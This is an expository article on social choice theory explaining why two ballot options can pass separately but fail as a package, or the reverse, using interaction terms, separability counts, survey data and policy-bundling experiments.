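# Substitutes and complements in group decisions: why two options can pass apart but fail together, or pass only together

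## Two options, four outcomes: the basic concepts

Social choice theory studies how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A group may approve each of two proposals on its own but reject the two together, or approve them together but reject each on its own. Either pattern can be consistent, because adopting both proposals is a different outcome from adopting only one, and a sensible voter may rank it anywhere relative to the other outcomes.

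Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, give a simple case of each. In the first, a voter likes two bond issues about equally but fears that if both pass, the state's credit rating will fall or interest rates will rise. She would rather have either one alone than neither, but would rather have neither than both. Such a choice can arise because American state and local governments commonly need voters' consent to issue bonds (Pearson-Merkowitz, Dyck and colleagues 2026, *Bonds on the Ballot*), so one ballot may carry several bond issues. In the second case, one proposition would lengthen prison sentences for certain crimes and the other would build new prisons. A voter who thinks the jails are already overcrowded may rank passing both first, passing neither second, new prisons alone third, and longer sentences alone last.

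In *Combinatorial Voting*, Ahn and Oliveros (2010) use California's 2006 election to illustrate the first kind of voter. Proposition 1A reserved gasoline taxes for transportation, and Proposition 1B issued $20 billion in bonds for the same purpose. Someone who wanted some extra funding but worried about the state's finances could support either measure on its own, yet prefer both failing to both passing. Both passed by large margins, but the vote totals don't show how many voters held that view.

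### Four outcomes, two questions

An option is a proposal, project or measure that a group can adopt or not, either alone or with other options. Two options, A and B, give four possible outcomes: neither (the status quo), A alone, B alone, and both. A voter who is never indifferent between outcomes can rank the four in 24 ways.

When A and B appear on a ballot as two yes-or-no questions, a voter who answers both can fill it in only four ways, so voters with different rankings among the 24 must sometimes cast the same ballot. Brams and colleagues point out that the usual count treats a yes on B as support for B whatever happens to A. This assumes that the voter prefers both measures to A alone, and also prefers B alone to neither. The prison voter fits the first assumption but not the second. He wants new prisons (B) if longer sentences (A) pass but not otherwise, and neither a yes nor a no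 on B can express that condition.

Such a voter may vote on each question to match her favourite outcome. Lang and Xia (2016), in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, call this voter optimistic, because she acts as if every other question will go her way. An optimistic bond voter whose favourite outcome is the first bond issue alone votes yes on the first and no on the second, although she would rather have the second alone than neither.

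A voter approves an option or package if she prefers it to the status quo. A group approves it if a majority of its members do, unless the rules set another threshold. A voter's ballot may not reflect this preference, so a "no" can be a poor guide to what she approves.

Separate votes give each option its own yes-or-no question. In the general form, which *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) sets out under the name "voting by quotas", each voter names the set of options she wants, and option *a* passes if at least *q*ₐ voters include it:

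adopted set = { *a* : number of voters whose set contains *a* ≥ *q*ₐ }

Under simple majority rule, *q*ₐ is the smallest whole number greater than half the number of voters. Whether an option passes depends only on its own vote count.

A package is two or more options put to a single yes-or-no vote. A voter who faces a package of A and B compares "both" with "neither", because the vote cannot produce A alone or B alone. Garrett and McCubbins, in *When Voters Make Laws*, describe the same limit for a single bond measure, which voters cannot amend, so they choose between the status quo and the measure as drafted.

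### The interaction term

A ranking gives the order of the outcomes and leaves out how far apart they are. To capture the distances, let *v* be the value a voter places on an outcome, with the value of "neither" set to zero. Then

*v*(both) = *v*(A) + *v*(B) + *s*

where *s* is the interaction term, the amount that having both adds to, or takes from, the sum of the separate values. Gentzkow (2006), in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, builds the same equation into a study of people who read print newspapers, online newspapers or both. He writes the term as a difference between two differences:

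*s* = [*v*(both) − *v*(B)] − [*v*(A) − *v*(neither)]

The first bracket is what A adds once B is in place, and the second is what A adds on its own. Swapping A and B leaves *s* unchanged, so *s* describes the pair rather than either option alone.

Options are substitutes for a voter when her *s* is negative and complements when it is positive. With invented but suitable numbers, the two opening cases and two milder ones look like this:

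| Voter | *v*(A) | *v*(B) | *v*(both) | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond voter (strong substitutes) | 4 | 3 | −2 | −9 |
| Prison voter (strong complements) | −5 | −2 | 3 | +10 |
| Voter who sees no interaction | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Voter who sees mild substitutes | 4 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

As the last row shows, a voter can see two options as substitutes and still approve the pair. If she approves each option alone, she rejects the pair only when the interaction *s* is negative enough to outweigh the two values combined, which here means below −7. The prison voter approves the pair only when *s* is above +7, enough to outweigh the combined loss he expects from the two measures separately.

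In participatory budgeting, residents vote on the projects their city should fund. According to *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), researchers almost always treat these projects as independent, as in the third row. This assumption is convenient but often doubtful for two projects that serve the same need or strain the same budget.

The vocabulary varies between fields. Economists usually call two goods substitutes if a higher price for one raises demand for the other. Gentzkow shows that this definition agrees with the sign of *s* in his two-good model. Voters pay no separate price for each option, so in elections the definition has to rest on the sign of *s* alone. Lacy and Niou (2013), in *Nonseparable Preferences and Issue Packaging in Elections*, use "positive" and "negative" complements where most economists would say complements and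 substitutes. They also point out that the label is arbitrary for issues with no natural direction. The label has meaning only once it is clear what happens if a proposal fails. For example, rewording "build the prisons" as "cancel the prisons", with construction now the status quo, flips the sign of *s*.

### Separable preferences

A voter's preferences are separable if what she wants on any issue, or set of issues, does not depend on the outcome of the others. With two options, A is worth *v*(A) to her if B fails and *v*(A) + *s* if B passes. Her preferences are separable if these two values have the same sign and the corresponding values for B, *v*(B) and *v*(B) + *s*, also share a sign.

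The mild-substitutes voter values A at 4 without B and 2 with it, and B at 3 without A and 1 with it. She wants each option whether or not the other passes, so her preferences are separable even though her interaction term is −2. The bond voter's preferences are not separable, because A is worth 4 to her alone and −5 once B has passed. An interaction of zero guarantees separability (ties aside), but separable preferences can also have a nonzero interaction. The two ideas are easy to confuse because both describe how one option affects a voter's view of the other, but separability depends only on whether she still favors or opposes it, while the interaction term measures how much its value changes.

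Of the 24 possible rankings of four outcomes, Brams and colleagues count eight that are separable, meaning that the voter's wish on each proposition doesn't depend on the result of the other. With three propositions, only 384 of the 40,320 possible rankings, under 1%, are separable. Real voters don't choose their rankings at random, so the share of them with separable preferences could be far higher. But preferences can be nonseparable for ordinary reasons, such as concern about the total cost, which Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011) modelled in *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*.

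The words "or set of issues" in the definition matter only when there are three or more options. *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, a textbook chapter on referendums, gives the example of a dessert made from chocolate syrup, milk and ice cream. The eater prefers having each ingredient to going without it, whatever else is in the bowl, so each ingredient passes the test singly. But if he can add only syrup or only milk, he picks syrup when there is ice cream (a sundae) and milk when there is none, since a glass of milk is better than a glass of plain syrup. His ranking of syrup-and-milk combinations therefore depends on the ice cream, so his preferences are not separable. Only 96 of the 40,320 possible rankings pass the test for sets as well as for single options.

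### Worse than nothing, or worse than one alone

"The voters rejected the pair" can mean that they prefer passing neither option to passing both, or that they prefer passing only one of the options to passing both. Voters can prefer both options to neither and still prefer one option alone to both.

The same textbook chapter has an example that shows the gap well, though it uses it for another purpose. A college is short of parking. Proposal 1 would double the price of a student permit, and Proposal 2 would build a garage. Three roommates rank the outcomes as follows:

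| Rank | Dave | Mike | Pete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price rise only | Garage only | Neither |
| 2 | Garage only | Both | Garage only |
| 3 | Both | Price rise only | Price rise only |
| 4 | Neither | Neither | Both |

"Both" beats "neither" two to one, since Dave and Mike prefer any change to the way things are now. But "both" loses to "garage only" three to nothing. So the group approves the package, yet would unanimously drop the price rise if given the choice. Dave might value the price rise at 5, the garage at 4 and both at 3. His interaction term is then −6, which makes the second measure unwelcome once he has the first but still leaves him preferring both to neither.

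The names of the two group reversals describe which outcomes the group approves over the status quo. In separate-only approval, the group approves each option alone but rejects the two together. In joint-only approval, it approves the two together but rejects each alone. The roommates show neither pattern, because Dave and Mike prefer each option alone, and also the pair, to the status quo.

Among the roommates' four possible outcomes, "garage only" is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the others, one at a time. It beats "price rise only" by two to one, "both" by three to nothing and "neither" by two to one. Yet if the three vote separately on the two proposals, each following his first choice, each proposal gets only one yes and fails. They end up with "neither", which two of them rank last. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, state more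 generally that when some voters have nonseparable preferences, majority votes on each issue may fail to select a Condorcet winner even when one exists.

Sometimes none exists. Suppose three voters all put "neither" last and rank the rest in these orders:

- A alone, B alone, both
- B alone, both, A alone
- both, A alone, B alone

By two to one, the group prefers A alone to B alone, B alone to adopting both, and adopting both to A alone. This is a majority cycle, in which majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Whichever of the three outcomes the group adopts, two of its three members would rather have another. Approval doesn't help the group choose, because all three voters approve all three outcomes.

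### Two senses of "compatible"

Everything so far assumes that "both" is a real outcome, which is not always true. When the Swiss parliament answers a popular initiative with a counter-proposal, Switzerland's *Federal Act on Political Rights* provides for three questions on one ballot paper. Voters state whether they prefer the initiative to current law, whether they prefer the counter-proposal to current law, and which of the two should take effect if both win. If both do win, the answers to the third question decide which one becomes law. The Swiss government scheduled such a vote for 8 March 2026, on an initiative to protect cash and its direct counter-proposal, according to SwissCommunity's *Votes and Elections* (2026). A voter can consistently say yes to both texts, because each yes means only that she prefers that text to current law, not that she wants the two together.

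Drafters can also create this incompatibility on purpose. Opponents of a proposed tax on California's billionaires wrote rival measures for 2026. Ballotpedia reports that one included a clause overriding any competing measure on taxing personal assets that received fewer votes. The Mendocino Voice describes another, on audits of programs funded by new taxes, that would also prevail or give way depending on the vote count. If two such measures pass, only the one with more votes takes effect.

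The bond issues differ because a state can sell both sets of bonds, and the obstacle is what voters think of the result. "Compatible" can therefore mean either that a group can carry out both options or that voters are content to have both. The first meaning depends on law, money or physics, and the second on *v*(both). The second is also ambiguous in the same way as the parking case, because a voter may prefer the pair to nothing but prefer one part alone to the pair. If the options cannot both take effect, there is no *v*(both) to measure, so a vote for one or the other is not evidence that voters see them as substitutes. The puzzles of separate-only and joint-only approval concern options that a group could adopt together.

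### From one voter to a group

Lang and Xia describe a town that may build a swimming pool, a tennis court, both or neither. There are 2*k* + 1 voters. The first *k* like the pool best, then the tennis court, then neither, and put both last. The next *k* have the same ranking with the pool and the court swapped. The remaining voter likes both best, and prefers either one to nothing. All 2*k* + 1 voters approve each facility alone, yet 2*k* of them prefer neither to both. This is about as stark as separate-only approval can be, and it arises because nearly every voter has the same pattern of preferences as the group.

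Someone who saw only the three majority verdicts (yes to the pool, yes to the court, no to the pair) could not tell whether the group reversed itself because the options interact in voters' minds or because of the way their votes are added. A majority vote counts how many people are on each side but ignores how strongly they feel, and the majorities for the pool and the court may consist of different people.

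## Why one voter may want either option but not both, or both but neither alone

Voters usually have ordinary reasons for valuing two options differently together than separately. The options may do the same job, draw on the same money, or together push policy too far in one direction. They may also work only in combination, or each may make the other tolerable.

### Redundancy and shared budgets

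Suppose a college is 300 parking spaces short and has two sites, either of which could hold a 300-space garage. A voter values ending the shortage at 10 and puts the cost of each garage at 6. Either garage alone is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to her, but both together are worth 10 − 12 = −2, because the second adds cost but no benefit. Her interaction term *s* is −2 − (4 + 4) = −10, because adding the separate values counts the benefit of 10 twice. More generally, if two options each cost *c* and deliver the same benefit *b*, which she can enjoy only once, then *s* = −*b*. She wants either one but not both when *b* is between *c* and 2*c*.

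A shared budget can have a similar effect on options that have nothing else in common, such as a library and a bus lane, if each extra dollar of spending hurts the voter more than the last. That happens if the city is close to a borrowing limit, or if more borrowing would raise its interest rate, as the bond voter feared. If every dollar hurts the voter equally, the harm from paying for both projects is the sum of the harms from paying for each, and *s* is zero.

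Golenbiewski and colleagues proved that, in their model, concern about the total bill makes preferences nonseparable in all but the most extreme cases. An example simpler than their full model shows why. A voter ranks outcomes only by how close total spending comes to her target. A costs $30 million and B costs $50 million, so total spending can be $0, $30 million, $50 million or $80 million. If her target is $35 million, she ranks A alone first, then B alone, then neither, then both. Any target between $25 million and $40 million gives this ranking, so she would accept either measure alone but not both. Her preferences are separable only if her target is below $15 million, when she wants each measure to fail whether or not the other passes, or above $65 million, when she wants each to pass whether or not the other does.

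Whatever her target, she would never approve the pair but reject each part alone. If $80 million is closer to her target than zero is, then $30 million and $50 million are closer too. Concern about the total bill can explain why a voter wants either option but not both, though not why a voter wants both but neither alone.

Golenbiewski and colleagues also proved that when voters are cost-conscious and no two outcomes cost the same, there is always a weak Condorcet winner, an outcome that may tie with others but loses to none of them in a majority vote. There is also always a weak Condorcet loser, an outcome that beats no other. In the simplified version, the winner is the favorite outcome of the voter with the middle target. Against any cheaper outcome, it gets the votes of that voter and everyone with a higher target, who together make up at least half the electorate. By the same argument,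 it also loses to no costlier outcome.

Finally, they show that such preferences are rare in randomly generated electorates. The simplified voter can have only six of the 24 possible rankings, so ten voters with random rankings would all fit the pattern less than once in a million tries. A simulation with random rankings would therefore almost never contain an electorate that worries about cost in this way, however common that worry is in real life.

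### Balance, prerequisites and side conditions

Some options push policy in the same direction, and a voter may want one push but not two. Lacy, Niou and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Preferences for Divided Government*, work through an example with party control of the American presidency and Congress. Policy comes out as a weighted average of the positions of the parties that hold the two branches:

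policy = *w* × (president's party) + (1 − *w*) × (Congress's party)

Suppose the Democrats are at 2 on a left–right scale, the Republicans are at 6, and the president's weight *w* is 0.6. Policy is then at 4.4 under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, 6 under Republicans in both branches, 3.6 under a Democratic president and a Republican Congress, and 2 under Democrats in both. A voter at 5 ranks the outcomes in that order, from best to worst.

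This preference can be written as an interaction by treating Democratic control of both branches as the status quo and each Republican victory as an option. If the voter loses one unit of value for each unit of distance, a Republican president is worth 2.4 to her, a Republican Congress 1.6, and both together 2.0, so her *s* is −2. A Republican president brings policy within 0.6 of her position, and adding a Republican Congress would move it past that position. Her ranking depends on how she thinks power is divided between the branches. If she thinks the president's weight is 0.4, she would most like the Republicans to hold Congress alone.

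Two options can be complements when one is a prerequisite for the other. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (Beveridge and Calaway, 2020) describes a city that votes on whether to sponsor a new sports team and whether to build a stadium. One reasonable voter ranks both first, the team alone second, neither third and the stadium alone last. She wants the team whether or not the stadium is built, but she wants the stadium only if the team comes.

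Each option can also depend on the other. Suppose a city votes separately on the two halves of a bridge. Each half costs 3, and the complete bridge brings a benefit of 10. Half a bridge is useless, so either half alone has a net value of −3, while both together have a net value of 10 − 6 = 4, which makes *s* +10. The two garages are the opposite case, because the first garage delivers the whole benefit and the second adds nothing.

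A voter may accept an unwelcome measure only if another is adopted with it. Bjorkman, Gravelle and Hodge (2018), in *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem*, mention a voter who supports a property-tax increase only if a proposal to improve roads also passes. In an older example, from a set of graduate students' reading notes (Wikisum's *Lacy*), many Americans wanted their journalists to have free access to the Communist bloc in any case, but would admit Communist journalists to the United States only if the bloc admitted American ones.

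An ordinary trade can easily look like a side condition. If a voter values the roads at 5 and the tax at −3, with no interaction between them, the package is worth 2 to her and she approves it. But she accepts the tax only to get the roads, and if the roads were going to pass anyway, she would still want the tax to fail. For her to want the tax once the roads have passed, *s* must be greater than 3, as it might be if she expected the city to pay for the roads out of the school budget without the tax. She would approve the package in either case, so her vote on it doesn't reveal which kind of voter she is.

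### How strong the interaction has to be

Whether an interaction changes what a voter wants depends on its size relative to the separate values. Take a voter with *v*(A) = 4 and *v*(B) = 3, and let the options become stronger and stronger substitutes:

| *s* | *v*(both) | A's value once B has passed | B's value once A has passed | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | both, A, B, neither |
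| −3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | A, both, B, neither |
| −5 | 2 | −1 | −2 | A, B, both, neither |
| −8 | −1 | −4 | −5 | A, B, neither, both |

When *s* is −2, she still wants both. Once *s* falls below −3, B is no longer worth adding to A, although A is still worth adding to B. Below −4, neither is worth adding to the other, so the pair is worse than either option alone. She would still vote for the pair over neither until *s* fell below −7. A vote between "both" and "neither" can therefore fail to reveal quite a strong interaction. At −5, for example, she would vote yes even though she would be glad to drop either part.

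Complements have a similar set of thresholds. Let *v*(A) = −1 and *v*(B) = −2, so that she rejects each option alone:

| *s* | *v*(both) | A's value once B has passed | B's value once A has passed | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | neither, A, B, both |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | neither, A, both, B |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | neither, both, A, B |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | both, neither, A, B |

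Here the thresholds are 1, 2 and 3. At 2.5, the voter would want the second option to pass if either one already had, but she would prefer that neither pass. At 4, the pair is worth 1 to her, so she approves the two together but rejects each one alone.

In the top row of each table, the interaction is too small to make her preferences nonseparable.

### Counting the rankings

A voter can strictly rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which fall into three groups of eight according to where she places the opposite of her favorite. "Neither" is the opposite of "both", and "A alone" is the opposite of "B alone". If the opposite comes last, Lacy and colleagues call her preferences separable. If it comes third, they call them partially nonseparable, because what she wants on one option depends on the other option's result, but not the reverse. If it comes second, they call them completely nonseparable,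 because what she wants on each option depends on the other's result.

Separate-only and joint-only approval both belong to the completely nonseparable group, which has eight rankings. Two show separate-only approval, with A alone and B alone first in either order, then neither, then both. Two show joint-only approval, with both first, then neither, then A alone and B alone in either order. In the remaining four, the voter either most wants exactly one option but prefers both to neither, or most wants neither but prefers both to just one.

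For three measures, the count of 384 from Brams and colleagues covers voters whose wish on each single measure is independent of the others. A voter who always wants each measure to pass ranks all three passing first, none passing last, and each pair above the two single measures it contains. There are 48 such rankings. In 36 of them, all the pairs rank above all the singles (six orders of the pairs times six orders of the singles). In the other 12, one measure alone, say A, ranks above the pair that leaves it out. Any of the three measures could instead be one she always wants to fail, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions and 8 × 48 = 384 rankings.

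The stricter count of 96 also covers sets of measures, so a voter who prefers A alone to B alone must also prefer A with C to B with C. The order of the single measures then fixes the order of the pairs, so only 12 of the 48 rankings qualify, and 8 × 12 = 96. The other 288 rankings belong to voters who know how they want each measure decided but would need to know the result on one before choosing between the other two.

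If voters' rankings were random, long ballots would do a very poor job of capturing their preferences. Beveridge and Calaway cite a proof that, as the number of issues grows, the probability that a random ranking has no separable issue or group of issues (apart from the full set) approaches 1. But party loyalties and general views about tax and government make some rankings far more common than others.

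Lacy and colleagues have data from several American surveys that asked people to rank the four combinations of party control of the presidency and Congress. If all rankings were equally common, a third of respondents would have separable preferences. The actual shares were about 85% in a 2004 survey, 81% in 2008 and 63% in 2010. In 2004, two of the 24 possible rankings accounted for 62% of the answers. Both rankings put the respondent's own party in control of both branches first, her party holding only the presidency second, her party holding only Congress third, and the other party in control of both last.

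Voters with completely nonseparable preferences for divided government prefer either split to control by either party. They were rare in the 2004 and 2008 surveys, at 1.6% and 4.4%, but the figure for 2010 was 16.3%. List order explains part of the jump, because the 2010 survey did not fully shuffle the answers. Among respondents who saw the two divided outcomes first, 36% favored some form of divided government, compared with 26% of those who saw them last. Lacy and colleagues think some of the rest may be real, since 2010 was a midterm election in which an unpopular president's party held both branches.

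Question wording matters even more. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked whether it is better for one party to control both branches or for control to be split. Between 40% and 57% of respondents chose split control in surveys from 1992 to 2012. Lacy and colleagues argue that many of them were ordinary partisans. A Democrat who expects a Republican Congress may choose "split" because the question gives her no way to ask for Democrats in both branches.

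### Policies with more than two settings

Taxes and spending can take many levels, and political scientists usually treat such issues as positions on scales. A voter has an ideal point, her favorite combination of positions, and likes a policy less the further it lies from that point. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the distances, with their signs, between a policy and her ideal on two scales. A quadratic loss with a cross term gives the policy's value as

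*U* = −(*a*₁*d*₁² + *a*₂*d*₂² + 2*a*₁₂*d*₁*d*₂)

The weights *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure how much she cares about each scale, and *a*₁₂ measures the interaction between them. The link with *s* is direct. If option A moves policy *x* units up the first scale and option B moves it *y* units up the second, comparing the four outcomes cancels every term but one:

*s* = −2*a*₁₂*xy*

A positive *a*₁₂ therefore makes moves in the same direction substitutes and moves in opposite directions complements.

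Stoetzer and Zittlau's *Multidimensional spatial voting with non-separable preferences* uses the square root of the same loss, which ranks policies identically, and illustrates it with an economic scale and a cultural one. Suppose both weights are 1, the cross term is 0.5, and two parties are each one unit too far right on economics for a voter. One party matches her cultural position exactly, for a loss of 1. The other is half a unit too liberal, for a loss of 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. She prefers the second party, even though it is further from her ideal on culture and no closer on economics. Once a party's economic position is fixed at *d*₁, her favorite cultural position shifts by −(*a*₁₂/*a*₂)*d*₁, which here is half a unit in the liberal direction.

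On a continuous scale, any nonzero cross term shifts the voter's preferred position, so her preferences are nonseparable exactly when the options interact. On a yes-or-no question, a small interaction can leave her answer unchanged. Surveys that offer many answer levels should therefore show more nonseparable preferences than yes-or-no surveys on the same subjects.

### Survey evidence on policy issues

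Lacy and Niou report a 2004 American survey that measured such shifts directly. Respondents chose one of seven levels of taxation, from 50% lower to 50% higher, on the assumption that the government would cut education spending by a quarter. They then chose again on the assumption that it would raise education spending by a quarter. Anyone whose answer changed counted as having nonseparable preferences. The survey covered twelve issues, including these five:

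| Issue | Depending on | Respondents | Positive complements | Negative complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Education spending | 623 | 46.7% | 7.2% |
| Medicare spending | Defense spending | 621 | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| Immigration | National health care | 628 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Same-sex marriage | Same-sex adoption | 621 | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Background checks for gun owners | Assault weapons ban | 451 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

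In the survey, 54% of respondents wanted a different tax level depending on education spending, and most of them wanted the two to rise and fall together. On Medicare and defense, about as many wanted the two to move in opposite directions as wanted them to move together. The same pair of policies can apparently be substitutes for one person and complements for another. But careless answers would also count as nonseparable, and would probably split fairly evenly between the two directions, so the even split on Medicare is weaker evidence than the lopsided one on taxes. The 54% also includes people whose answers changed by only one step on a seven-step scale, so it is a poor guide to how many would switch from yes to no on a particular tax measure.

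Less direct evidence comes from polls in which people's answers change with the order of the questions. Dean Lacy's *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses* (2001) proposes that a respondent who hears the tax question first answers with current education spending in mind. If she has just asked for more education spending, she answers the tax question as if she had got it. *Errata* (Lacy 2001) restates and proves the exact condition, which is that her answer depends on the order only if her preferences are nonseparable and the outcome she asked for on the other issue differs from what she takes to be the status quo. Someone who is content with current education spending gives the same answer on taxes in either order, however closely she links the two.

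Lacy's telephone survey of a random sample in Franklin County, Ohio, found nonseparable preferences among much of the public on a wide range of issues. According to Wikisum, question order affected answers most on the pairs of issues with the most such respondents, as the theory predicts. A rival explanation is that poorly informed people are more easily swayed by whatever question came before. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (Lacy, 2001) reports two survey experiments in which nonseparability explained the order effects, while political information, partisanship and ideology did not. The students who wrote the Wikisum notes were unconvinced by the Ohio study's test of the rival explanation because it measured information with only three factual questions, such as which party controlled the House.

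Stoetzer and Zittlau instead inferred the cross term from people's choices among parties or candidates. They scaled it to run from −1 for perfect complements to 1 for perfect substitutes, and estimated it for three elections:

| Election | Voters | Scaled cross term | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands 1979 | 529 | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1 |
| United States 2008 | 1,133 | 0.67 | 0.19 to 1 |
| Germany 2009 | 619 | 0.49 | 0.06 to 0.85 |

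Economic and cultural positions were substitutes in all three. A voter who found a party too conservative on economics objected to it less if it was too liberal on culture than if it was too conservative on culture as well.

Including the cross term also raised the estimated weight of cultural issues in Dutch votes from zero to a modest level. But it hardly improved the model's predictions. The expected share of correct predictions rose from 49% to 50% in the Netherlands and from 75% to 76% in the United States, and stayed at 60% in Germany. The method also assumes that every voter in a country has the same cross term, which the Medicare answers in Lacy and Niou's survey give some reason to doubt.

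*Vote Choice and the Nonseparability of Economic and Social Issues* (2020), a later analysis of American presidential elections from 1996 to 2016, again found that economic and social issues act as substitutes. It interprets this as a sign that a single underlying left–right dimension partly structures people's votes. On that reading, the interaction has a different source than in the garage and bridge examples. Economic and social policy need not affect each other, and a voter may be judging how far left or right the whole package is.

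## How voters' interactions change a group's verdict

A package's support is the share of voters whose own interaction term leaves the pair worth more to them than the status quo:

support for the package = share of voters with *v*(A) + *v*(B) + *s* > 0

### A worked illustration

Suppose voters' values for each option follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *d*, which measures how widely voters differ. The correlation *r* between the two values ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when voters who like A tend to like B too. Assume for now that every voter has the same *s* and that the two values are jointly normal, so their sum also follows a bell curve.

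Each option's support is then Φ(*m*/*d*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below *z*. The sum *v*(A) + *v*(B) has mean 2*m* and variance *d*² + *d*² + 2*rd*², which makes its standard deviation *d*√(2 + 2*r*). Adding *s* moves this curve sideways without changing its width, so

support for the pair = Φ( (2*m* + *s*) / (*d*√(2 + 2*r*)) )

With invented values, and with *d* = 1 and *r* = 0, the formulas give:

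| *m* | *s* | Each option alone | The pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 42.1% | 38.9% | all fail |
| −0.2 | 0.6 | 42.1% | 55.6% | joint-only approval |
| 0.2 | 0 | 57.9% | 61.1% | all pass |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 57.9% | 44.4% | separate-only approval |

Without an interaction (*s* = 0), the pair's support depends on 2*m*, which has the same sign as *m*, so support for the pair falls on the same side of 50% as support for each option alone. This result relies on the symmetry of the bell curve and can fail when the distribution is lopsided.

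Two options pass only together when *m* is negative and the interaction *s* is above −2*m*, and they pass only separately when *m* is positive and *s* is below −2*m*. The verdict is therefore easiest to reverse when the options are closely contested. If each option has 49% support, an interaction above about 0.05 standard deviations is enough for them to pass together. If each has 30%, the interaction must be above about 1.05.

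A group can show a pattern that few of its voters share. In the joint-only row, the interaction raises the pair's support by about 17 percentage points, but only about 3% of voters reject each option alone and approve the two together. The other 14 points come from voters who like one option and dislike the other more. A voter who values A at 1 and B at −1.3 values the pair at −0.3 without the interaction, so she rejects it. With the interaction, she values it at 0.3 and approves it. Her preferences are still separable, because she wants A and doesn't want B whether or not the other option passes. So a survey that finds few voters with nonseparable preferences does not rule out a reversal caused by interactions.

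### Relaxing the assumptions

Suppose only some voters see an interaction, and they are spread evenly through the electorate. In the joint-only case, about two-thirds of voters must see an *s* of 0.6 for the pair to pass. If *s* is 1.2, about a third is enough. If fewer than 18% see any interaction, the pair fails however strong the interaction is, because a voter who feels strongly still has only one vote. Far fewer voters need to see the interaction if it is concentrated among opponents whose votes it would change. The pair starts with 38.9% support, so changing the votes of a little over 11% of the electorate would be enough.

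Voters may also disagree about the sign of *s*. If a random half see an *s* of 0.6 and the rest see −0.6, the pair gets 39.8%, barely more than with no interaction. But the two groups' effects don't always cancel. If the people who see substitutes would have voted against the pair anyway, seeing substitutes loses it no votes, and the people who see complements can provide enough extra votes to pass it.

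Correlation between tastes changes the pair's margin but not how large *s* must be for the pair to pass under simple majority rule, because *r* appears only in the denominator of the formula. With *m* at −0.2 and *s* at 0.6, the pair gets 57.9% of the vote if *r* is −0.5 and 54.6% if *r* is 0.5. When people who like A tend to dislike B, voters' combined values for the two vary less, so the same interaction leads more of them to support the pair.

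A supermajority rule can make either reversal easier. Suppose an option or pair needs 60% support to pass. Two options with 57.9% each fail separately, but the pair passes with 61.1% even without any interaction, so joint-only approval under such a rule is weak evidence of complements. Two options with 61.8% each pass separately, but an *s* of −0.25 pulls the pair just below 60%. Under simple majority rule, *s* would have to be below −0.6 for that pair to fail. A supermajority rule can also prevent joint-only approval when the options are far short of the requirement. For example, the pair with 55.6% in the table would no longer pass.

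### What experiments on policy packages can detect

Measuring an interaction requires support for A alone, support for B alone and support for both, on a scale where adding the two separate values makes sense. Most experiments on policy packages lack at least one of these, often because researchers designed them to study something else.

In *Social acceptance factors of mobility-related policy packages*, Helferich and Tröger (2026) surveyed 2,275 residents of two German states. They randomly assigned each person to see four incentives for low-carbon transport, four restrictions on cars, or all eight measures, with or without a message that randomly selected citizens had helped to design the package. Average acceptance on a five-point scale was 3.52 for the incentives, 2.55 for the restrictions and 2.95 for all eight (3.00 with the message). But these are averages of ratings for individual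 measures, and nobody rated the package as a whole. The results are still relevant to the narrower idea that people mind restrictions less when incentives come with them. If seeing the measures together had no effect on their ratings, all eight should average about 3.04, and the actual averages were slightly lower.

Other experiments ask about the whole package but leave out one of its parts. Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, asked 2,521 American adults about four climate policies, either alone or each paired with something else. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support changed as follows:

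| Added policy | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 |
| Social justice measures | −0.05 |
| Infrastructure upgrades | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 (not significant) |

The pause on regulations put liberals off without winning over conservatives, and the social justice measures did the reverse. Neither drop in support requires an interaction, because a voter who dislikes the added policy will like the package less even if *s* is zero. The infrastructure result is more suggestive of an interaction, because polls show that infrastructure spending is popular across parties. If people simply added up values, including it should have raised support. People may have seen the two parts as substitutes, or they may have answered with something like an average of their feelings about each. The data can't separate these explanations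 because no group rated infrastructure alone on the same scale.

Earlier experiments were more encouraging for advocates of packaging. According to Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, a summary of work by Bergquist and colleagues, support for climate proposals rose by 6 to 14 percentage points when they included a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionized clean energy jobs. A popular addition can raise support for a package simply because people value it on its own, so this gain doesn't show that the policies are complements either.

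### Packages built at random

Many researchers use conjoint experiments, in which people choose between packages whose contents vary. They compare many choices to estimate how much each measure raises or lowers support for a package. The usual analysis gives each measure one average effect, so it doesn't capture interactions between measures.

In *Examining public support for comprehensive policy packages to tackle unhealthy food environments*, Wahnschafft, Spiller and colleagues (2024) tested packages of up to seven food policies with 1,112 German voters. Support for a package averaged 65% and ranged from 43% to 81%. After choosing a package, respondents could swap it for any single measure in it, and did so in 47% of the choices. This means that many respondents who preferred a package to nothing would rather have had just one of its measures.

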